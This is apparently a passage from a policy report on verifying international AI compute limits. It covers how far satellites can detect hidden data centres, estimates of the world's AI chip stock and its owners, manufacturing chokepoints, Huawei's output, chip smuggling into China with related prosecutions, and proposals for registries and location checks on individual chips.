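A site just too small for satellites to find reliably could still train a large model. At the speed assumed in the previous section, 8,000 H100s would take 36 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and 72 days to match the compute used for GPT-4. This seriously weakens the cluster claim if models trained with GPT-4's compute are already dangerous, but only slightly if the danger begins at a hundred times that compute.

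The detection limit will probably get worse. Satellites detect heat, and newer chips do more computing for the same heat. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months and the record for computing every 7, so computing per megawatt at the largest sites doubles about every 23 months. If small sites follow, a 10-megawatt building will hold twice as many H100-equivalents in two years. Over the same period, even the slowest rate in the previous section would cut the compute needed for a given ability ninefold. Together, these two changes could give a developer at the detection limit about 18 times as much effective compute.

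Whether this matters to a treaty depends on where its limits lie. One of the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares would ban clusters of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, which is well within what satellites can detect. Another sets its ban at a tenth of that, at the edge of what they can detect. Both would also require licences for smaller clusters, of about 1,000 and 100 H100s respectively. The draft that Scher co-wrote would monitor clusters from 16 H100s upwards. Satellites could not find clusters that small, so enforcing that draft has to start with declarations and chip records.

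### Why the search fails before the other tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks. Inspectors must prevent banned work at the sites they monitor, make sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody declared. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that as the limit is lowered, finding undeclared chips becomes impossible first.

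Lowering the limit makes data centres harder to find from outside, because a site above the limit can be smaller and give off weaker signals, and more buildings resemble it. At monitored sites, a lower limit means more work for inspectors, but they still use the same method of checking each chip. If they can't establish what a site is doing, they can insist that its owner switch it off. Governments could also halt the production of new chips as a last resort, since only a small number of factories make them. There is no similar fallback when a search fails to find a site.

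This argument is about what happens as the limit falls, and it doesn't show which task is hardest today. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that the controls on monitored sites and new chips work as designed, and they leave out legal and commercial obstacles. Switching off data centres or closing chip factories would be an extraordinary demand on any government. Still, nuclear history supports their emphasis on hidden sites, because the IAEA's most serious failures involved plants it had not been told about.

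The search would be easier if every new chip went to a monitored site, because inspectors would need to look only for chips made before the agreement and the hidden stock could not grow. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want governments to monitor both chips and data centres, but they prefer to track chips and their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". They expect chip tracking to be more reliable, partly because developers may learn to train one model across several sites.

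Proposals for international agreements focus less on finding hidden data centres than on controls at known sites. Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals and found no measure for locating hidden sites in two of them, including *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*.

These size limits assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be difficult to conceal. The paper's rough ceiling for a hidden cluster, about a million H100-equivalents with no identified owner, is too high to be reassuring. Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater data centres are a less likely route for evasion than hidden sites on land, but still pose some risk.

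*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which Baker wrote with several colleagues, also expects that well-hidden sites will be hard to find from satellite pictures and public information. It proposes using these sources to pick out suspect buildings for inspectors to visit, much as the IAEA uses tips from intelligence agencies. The paper adds that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a site that satellites miss. Inspectors would also compare declared buildings with their plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to check that no hidden room contains an extra cluster.

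### What the chips are doing

Inspectors can locate a cluster without learning what it is being used for. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI were all using Colossus 2 in August 2026. A satellite picture of the cooling fans would look the same whichever company was training a model. AI companies and data centre owners often keep their arrangements secret, so outsiders may not know who the users are.

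Power readings add little. Ansari notes that they alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular modelling or financial calculations, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. A training run also doesn't have to use much power. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average of 150 kilowatts, which is little more than the small centrifuge plant would use with inefficient machines.

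Software that classifies workloads (the jobs that chips are running) can do better. The 95% accuracy mentioned earlier comes from tests in which the software had data on network traffic, memory use and processor activity as well as power use. Most of those readings require access to the data centre's own systems, so an inspector could not get them from outside.

Even with such access, 95% accuracy would leave inspectors with many false alarms, because most jobs would be legitimate. Suppose they check 1,000 jobs, ten of which are secret training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag nine or ten of the secret runs and about 50 innocent jobs, so roughly five alarms in six would be false. The software would probably do worse against an owner who disguised the work.

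Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying workloads from power use and similar readings will be difficult when the owner is a state. They think it might work if inspectors could see the code for a short time, which would give them correctly labelled examples from the same site. They find it more promising to restrict the connections between groups of chips. For instance, a group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it and a slow link to everything else. The slow link would carry answers to users but not the much larger flow of data that a big training run needs.

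Inspectors would have to enter the building to set up and monitor these links, but would not need to see any code. The main difficulty is reinforcement learning, because a slow link could carry the model's practice attempts as easily as it carries answers to users.

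## How many AI chips exist, who owns them and who can make them

If satellites cannot find small clusters, an international agreement has to rely on knowing where the chips went. That works only if someone can account for nearly all the AI chips already sold, and if new ones come from a few factories that inspectors can watch.

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the combined speed of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Perhaps only 16 million H100-equivalents were running, because new chips can take weeks or months to install. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that world capacity was doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will probably ship another 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all companies combined had sold by the end of 2025.

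Because of this growth, a registry that recorded only new chips would cover most of the world's AI compute within about a year. The older chips would gradually fail, since Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years. By contrast, plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so plutonium from the 1950s still works in a bomb.

### Who owns the chips

Most of the chips belong to five American companies, the "hyperscalers" Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Using Epoch AI's data, *How to Catch a GPU* traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to named companies. It attributes 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group, which leaves 3.36 million with other or unknown owners.

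The 15.7 million seems to cover only seven companies, since Epoch AI's separate estimates for the hyperscalers, CoreWeave (which rents out AI chips) and xAI (now SpaceXAI) add up to almost exactly that number. The table's figure for the four hyperscalers other than Google is the 71% minus Google's share.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Main basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | Google's payments for its own TPUs, plus a share of Nvidia's sales |
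| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 9.3 million | Shares of Nvidia's and AMD's sales, plus Amazon's own chips |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | Chip counts and power capacity that the company published |
| xAI | 0.55 million | Capacity of its data centres in Memphis |
| Chinese customers | 1.12 million | Sales of Huawei chips and of foreign models designed for China |
| Others | 3.36 million | Whatever is left |

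Chip companies do not regularly publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. For Nvidia, it splits each quarter's AI computing revenue among the models on sale, then divides each model's share by its estimated price. The result depends heavily on that price. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion outside China from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

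Nvidia has released a few totals that can be used to check Epoch AI's estimates. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. That is quite close for an estimate based on revenue, but the model's Blackwell figure is 460,000 lower than Huang's, and that many Blackwells have the combined speed of more than a million H100s.

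Nvidia's figures are the best documented, and Amazon's are the least certain. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend from the central estimate by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The total also leaves out smaller chip designers and unsold stock. Nvidia alone held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales.

Dividing the chips among owners adds more error. Nvidia regularly discloses that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates to split that revenue among the companies, then checks whether the result fits what each company spent on buildings and equipment. The analysts' figures mostly date from 2024 or early 2025, so the split for the rest of 2025 involves some guesswork.

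Even a complete list of owners would not show who uses the chips or where they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company and does not estimate how many chips are in each country. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.19 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but both companies rented nearly all of them. A registry that lists only owners would therefore miss two of the developers regulators care about most.

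### What the unplaced chips could do

Most of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents with other owners are surely in ordinary commercial use. Smaller cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens, may own the majority. Others belong to national AI projects, which Nvidia says are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Tesla has reported owning 120,000. Chips smuggled into China would also be in this group, because Epoch AI's figure for China covers only official sales.

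Koopmanschap and Barten put the upper limit for a hidden cluster at about a million H100-equivalents. They assume that further research would identify the owners of most of the chips whose owners are still unknown. This is plausible, but nobody has published the breakdown that would confirm it.

At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s take 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold. A million H100-equivalents is enough for a hundred clusters of that size. If one owner combined them all, they could reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest of the proposed treaty limits, in the same 29 days.

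A cluster of 10,000 H100s is 0.05% of the stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, so a registry that covered 99.9% of the stock could miss two clusters of that size. As the stock grows, the same cluster becomes a smaller share of it, and the registry has to be more complete to rule out a hidden cluster of that size. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant.

The error in the chip figures, though, arises because outsiders have to estimate them from revenue and prices. Nvidia knows how many chips it has shipped, and a government could order it to hand over the serial numbers and the first buyers' names. That would remove most of the uncertainty about new chips, but it would not show what happened to them after the first sale.

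### Lithography, fabrication, packaging and memory

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design AI chips but all depend on the same few factories to make them. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia supplied 65.5% of the AI compute shipped by the five largest designers in the last quarter of 2025, Google about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and China's Huawei about 3%.

Manufacturing starts with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print the pattern of a circuit on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Light with a shorter wavelength can print smaller features. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies them. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to MacroPolo.

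TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. It accounts for about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. Manufacturers label each generation of the process with a size in nanometres, and a smaller number means that more transistors fit in the same area. MacroPolo lists only TSMC and Samsung as able to mass-produce chips at 5 nanometres and below.

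An AI chip also needs memory that delivers data fast enough to keep the logic dies busy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies, and three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* reports that HBM grew from about half the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, twice as much as the H200.

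The last difficult stage is advanced packaging, which joins the logic dies and the memory through thousands of tiny wires. TSMC dominates this stage too. *How to Catch a GPU* says that its process, called CoWoS, has no alternative at comparable scale or yield. Ordinary packaging is much less concentrated, and Chinese companies have about a quarter of that market.

Logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging have all been in short supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship and packages them about 8 weeks before. Inspectors at its plants could therefore count the chips some months before anyone could train a model on them. Nuclear inspectors have no comparable starting point, because uranium ore comes from many countries and several states can enrich it.

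Concentration has not prevented leaks. When analysts took apart Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip in 2025, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both in 2024 and 2025. A registry that began with finished chips would not have included these parts, because Huawei obtained them and arranged the assembly itself.

### How enrichment spread

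Commercial uranium enrichment is concentrated too. Russia's Rosatom, the European companies Urenco and Orano, and China's CNNC own nearly all of the world's capacity, about 60 million separative work units a year. A state needs only 5,400 units to produce one significant quantity of HEU, less than 0.01% of that annual capacity, so it can build its own small plant without relying on commercial suppliers.

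More than a dozen states have built enrichment plants. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors in the 1970s, took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, which was making HEU by the mid-1980s. His network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran's IR-1 centrifuge descends from the machines he copied. It is slow by modern standards, but the HEU it makes works as well in a bomb as HEU from the best centrifuge.

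Nobody has copied an EUV machine from stolen drawings. The drawings alone would not be enough, because ASML depends on specialised suppliers, including Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers. Centrifuges need precise machining and strong materials, but a determined middle-income country can master both. On this comparison, chipmaking is the better control point.

That advantage applies mainly to the best chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and wastes more silicon. A developer that needs a fixed number of operations can use slower chips if it has enough of them and can wait.

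### What China can make

Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, and SMIC makes a growing share of their logic dies. Estimates of how many chips Huawei produced in 2025 differ by a factor of four. In Epoch AI's comparison, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected 805,000, the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, and the US Commerce Department 200,000. Bloomberg reported about 300,000, but only for the 910C. Epoch AI's own estimate is 800,000, equivalent in computing power to about 530,000 Nvidia H100s.

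The American government may have counted only chips made entirely from Chinese parts, which would explain much of the gap, since so many of Huawei's parts came from TSMC and South Korea. But analysts outside government also disagree. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls 800,000 a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimates, but SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI consider a number close to that most likely.

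Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, which matches a Wall Street Journal report of the company's plans. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Huawei's output would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Another Chinese company, Cambricon, sold about 110,000 AI chips in 2025, each about a quarter as fast as an H100, and reportedly aims for 500,000 in 2026.

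Memory supply limits Huawei's AI chip output more than fabrication does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC devoted all of that capacity to Huawei, it could make tens of millions of logic dies a year. But Chinese companies were making very little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the start of 2026. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI thinks its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

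Huawei has found a partial way around the shortage. Half of its chips expected in 2026 are Ascend 950PRs, which probably use a slower and more common kind of memory than HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's input, which depends less on fast memory. Control over HBM can therefore slow Huawei down but not stop it from making AI chips.

Chinese companies owned AI compute equivalent to about 244,000 H100s at the beginning of 2024 and far more by the end of 2025, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. A growing share of that compute comes from domestic chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers would take about half of the country's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. Their software is still worse than Nvidia's. Chinese developers will probably prefer Western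 chips for training for at least the next few years when they can get them, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

### How long the concentration may last

Analysts mostly expect the leading producers to keep their position for the rest of the decade. Epoch AI thinks China probably won't produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, which would keep SMIC from going much beyond a 5-nanometre process. It expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Nvidia's lead in usable HBM should shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but its chips will also get more computing out of each gigabyte.

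The Council on Foreign Relations is more emphatic, saying that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's 2025 production would not give it half the computing power of Nvidia's output. It assumes that Huawei will make four million chips in 2027 and calculates that they would have 2% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. A hundred times the production it assumes for 2025 would be 80 million chips, with about 40% of Nvidia's computing power.

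These forecasts concern competition between China and the United States, for which Huawei's share of world output is the right measure, but verification depends on the absolute number of chips. Huawei's estimated production for 2026 is enough for 88 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Even 1% of Nvidia's output would be enough for 23. A treaty that controlled only ASML, TSMC and the three big memory companies would leave all of Huawei's chips outside the registry. Any agreement to track AI chips therefore needs Chinese factories to take part, however far behind they are. Inspectors would have to know about all of these factories, including those Huawei is building for itself, some of which are not subject to export controls, according to SemiAnalysis.

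Secret chip factories are a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody could hide a plant able to make frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex. They expect this to change as dangerous models come to need less compute and simpler chips become sufficient. Even then, a chip factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips.

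### Gaming cards

Gaming cards do much the same arithmetic as AI chips, and people own far more of them. Manufacturers have shipped roughly 30 to 50 million desktop graphics cards a year in the 2020s. If 200 million are in use and the average card is a thirtieth as fast as an H100, together they would equal nearly 7 million H100s, a third of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. These are round guesses, but they show that gaming cards have too much combined computing power to dismiss just because each card is slow.

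The main obstacle to training on gaming cards is getting them to work together. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card released in 2022, has about a sixth of the H100's speed at the kind of arithmetic used in training, and 24 gigabytes of memory compared with the H100's 80. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes of memory for each of a model's adjustable numbers, so a model with 70 billion of them needs about 1,120 gigabytes. That fits on 14 H100s or 47 RTX 4090s.

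Cards that share a model must constantly exchange results. H100s in the same server do this over special links at 900 gigabytes a second. The 4090 has no such link, so it uses the computer's ordinary expansion slot, which carries about 64 gigabytes a second. 4090s would therefore spend much more of their time waiting for data, and the problem gets worse as the model is spread over more cards.

The power these cards use also makes them harder to hide. About 60,000 of them would be needed to match the speed of 10,000 H100s. They would draw up to 27 megawatts, compared with 7 for the H100s, before counting cooling or the rest of the computers. That is well above the 10 megawatts at which data centres start to be reliably detectable by satellite.

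Price is not much of an obstacle. The 60,000 cards would cost $96 million at the 4090's launch price of $1,600, compared with $250 million for 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each. Nvidia protects its more expensive products partly through its gaming software licence, which forbids use in data centres except for cryptocurrency. The licence discourages cloud companies, but it would be unlikely to deter a government that was secretly breaking a treaty.

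Most proposals leave out gaming cards because tracking hundreds of millions of consumer products would be costly and intrusive, and few will help to train a large model. Most gaming cards also lack the built-in security features that some proposals would use to check what a chip is doing. *How to Catch a GPU* excludes gaming cards and does not settle whether they could be used to break an agreement. Of the eight proposals it compares, only the draft treaty that Scher co-wrote includes export controls on chips not made for AI.

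The United States has already had to draw a line between gaming cards and AI chips. In October 2023 it extended its export controls on China to chips as fast as Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card. Nvidia soon began selling a slightly slower version in China, the 4090D, which fell just below the limit.

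## Chips smuggled into China and the tracking of individual chips

No treaty has yet required anyone to account for AI chips. The closest test of such accounting is the American effort since 2022 to keep the best chips out of China. That effort depends on knowing where chips go after their first sale, as a chip registry would.

Chip smuggling into China is an imperfect test of how controls would work under a treaty. China never agreed to the current controls, and selling a restricted chip is legal there, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Under a treaty, the Chinese government would at least have promised to help. But most of the known smuggling went through traders seeking a profit, and a government hiding a forbidden project would probably take more care.

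### The controls since October 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on all advanced chips with certain characteristics, and tightened them a year later. Nvidia responded with a slower chip for China, the H20. It sold nearly $18 billion worth of H20s there, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the department restricted the chip in April 2025. The United States lifted that restriction in July, but the Chinese government then limited imports of the H20.

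President Trump's administration has since both loosened and tightened the rules. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

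In November 2026 the department said it would restrict chip shipments to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia that hold chips the companies cannot buy. Exporters will need licences for five countries, with an exception for businesses headquartered in the United States (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026).

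Ansari points out that export controls depend on someone being able to check who is using a chip after its sale and to notice if it passes through a third country. The controls provide no way to do either.

### How many chips got through

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published some of the first estimates. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds, or possibly the low thousands, of controlled AI chips would reach China that year, and expected larger smuggling operations to follow. Two years later, its researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025).

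Grunewald and Fist multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. Reporters for two American newspapers had each found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Grunewald and Fist used ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller a year. Values near the middle of those ranges on a logarithmic scale, 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips a year.

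Epoch AI extended this method to 2025 and added another that starts from chips leaving the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations up to the end of 2025 cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of them in two cases. Epoch AI reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

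Nearly all the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling into China comes from the share of smuggling that it assumes investigators detect. If three-quarters of the chips in the largest reported case reached China, along with half of those in the second largest and all of the rest, and the reports are 80% accurate overall, the reported cases account for about 153,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that investigators detect 25% of smuggling, which would make the true total about 610,000. If they detect 80%, the total is 190,000, and if they detect 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a similar range, 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 530,000. There is no direct evidence for the detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

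The method based on sellers gave a higher median, 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, had earlier estimated 452,000, with a range that overlaps Epoch AI's. But Zakaria started from the CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS model, so the agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

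According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia says the diversion that authorities and journalists have found is insignificant compared with the capacity China already has. Epoch AI's list of alleged cases is hard to reconcile with this claim. Without counting undetected smuggling, the chips in those cases provide about a quarter as much compute as China bought legally or made.

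### Two prosecutions and a missing inventory

The largest prosecution involves servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American company. In March 2026 the authorities charged one of its co-founders with illegally diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. He pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. According to the indictment, a front company bought $2.5 billion of the servers, which Epoch AI converts into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors explicitly allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. They also say that the front company could not store or use the quantities it ordered. The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the company long before the charges became public.

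In a smaller case, federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California company, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China while claiming they were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore. The indictment cites an order for 27 servers with H100s at about $7.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). With the usual eight chips per server, that is 216 chips at about $35,000 each.

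A packing list showed the 27 servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official by email that all of them had gone on to China. Prosecutors rely on emails like this one and on bank records, including more than $176 million that Earthmade received from two Malaysia-based shipping companies in 2024. The charges came about two years after most of the shipments, so even if they are proved, the chips could have been in use long before investigators reconstructed the route.

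The case that most resembles nuclear accountancy has not led to a prosecution so far. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference between imports and stock is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports.

Megaspeed says it complies with the law, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing chips went to China. American officials began investigating in 2024. Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added the company to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed firms.

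### Missing chips and missing plutonium

The plutonium discrepancy at Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant was also nearly 3%, but the operator and the government at least had measurements to argue over. Nobody has a closing balance for AI chips, except for a few companies such as Megaspeed. The 3% estimate for smuggled chips is based on court cases, press reports and assumptions about undetected crime, and the top of its range is more than five times the bottom.

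Inspectors would also have trouble recognising a missing chip. Chips give off no radiation, so a customs officer has to open a server and read the part numbers. A running server gives off only heat and electrical noise, as other computers do, and it leaves no particles that a laboratory could identify after someone has moved it.

Nor has anyone agreed how many missing chips should cause alarm. The answer depends on which training runs a treaty forbids and how long the owner can take over one. At the speed assumed earlier, an H100 can perform about 1.3×10²² FLOP in a year. The table uses the limits in existing laws and proposed treaties:

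| Limit on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Times that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would cover this number |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 8,300 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 790 | 830 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7,900 | 83 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79,000 | 8 |

A "significant quantity" of chips could therefore be anywhere from 80 to 79,000, and it would shrink each year as developers learned to do more with less compute. The last column overstates the immediate danger, because the smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers who may never combine them. Still, losing a few dozen chips would matter under the strictest limit, though hardly at all under the loosest.

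### A registry of numbered chips

A chip registry would need a unique identifier for each chip, and missile treaties offer a precedent. Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, every long-range missile and heavy bomber had its own identifier. Each government told the other when it moved one between declared sites, and inspectors could check the identifier on a missile against the list of identifiers.

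Identifiers on missiles made cheating easier to prove. An unlisted missile would have been evidence of a violation wherever inspectors found it, even if they didn't know how many others existed. Similarly, under a treaty that required registration, one unregistered AI chip would be enough to start an investigation.

Missiles are much easier to list than AI chips. The United States and Russia each had on the order of a thousand, all held by their own armed forces, while companies have sold millions of AI chips to private owners around the world. New START also depended on both countries' continued consent. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

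Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a random sample. If 3% of the chips in a registry have disappeared and inspectors ask to see 100 at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Smaller diversions require much larger samples. If a single cluster of 10,000 chips is missing from a stock of 20 million, inspectors would need to check about 6,000 for the same 95% chance. They could do better by concentrating on owners whose purchases look too large for their buildings, as the front company's did in the Super Micro case.

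A number printed on a chip is easy to copy, so a good registry would use cryptography. Nvidia already builds a secret key into each H100 at the factory. The chip can use this key to sign a message by adding a code that only the holder of the key can produce. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't use that key to forge one.

### How signal delay limits distance

A server at a known location can use the same signature to check where a chip is. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. The number is new each time, so nobody can record an answer in advance.

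Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight, and routers and the signing itself take time. Each millisecond of such delay adds 100 km to the radius within which the chip could be.

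Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be in a data centre across the strait in Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take almost 20 milliseconds even along a straight cable. A signed reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. The test is less useful near the Chinese border. In northern Vietnam, for instance, the server would have to be close to the data centre, and the chip would have to answer in about a millisecond.

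An owner can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is near an approved server, but a late or missing reply doesn't prove that the chip is in China. The network may be slow, or the chip may be switched off or in storage, so someone would have to follow up.

A check like this could have shortened the Earthmade investigation considerably. If the servers had been set up to answer from Kuala Lumpur, investigators would have had a reason to visit as soon as the replies stopped or became too slow, instead of having to wait for an email.

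### Two bills and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require chipmakers to verify the location of advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect diversion. Chipmakers could verify location through inspections, statements from the companies that hold the chips, or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Signals are the hardest of these to evade, according to MIT Technology Review. It also reports, by way of Infobae, that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, found them the cheapest.

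The bill's supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which President Trump would find hard to veto. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version already contains it. The leaders of both parties in the House have backed adding chip restrictions to the final text. But the measure was still pending on 3 December 2026, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The head of an advocacy group that favours AI safety rules estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass.

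In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course the company could track its chips. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

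The other bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people who report illegal exports. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark R. Warner's office. A House committee had approved its own version 43 to 1 in April, but the full House had not yet voted on it, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). Under the House version as introduced, an informant would receive 10–30% of any fine above $1 million that the government collected, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. These rewards may prove as useful as any tracking device, given how often outsiders' tips led nuclear inspectors to hidden plants.

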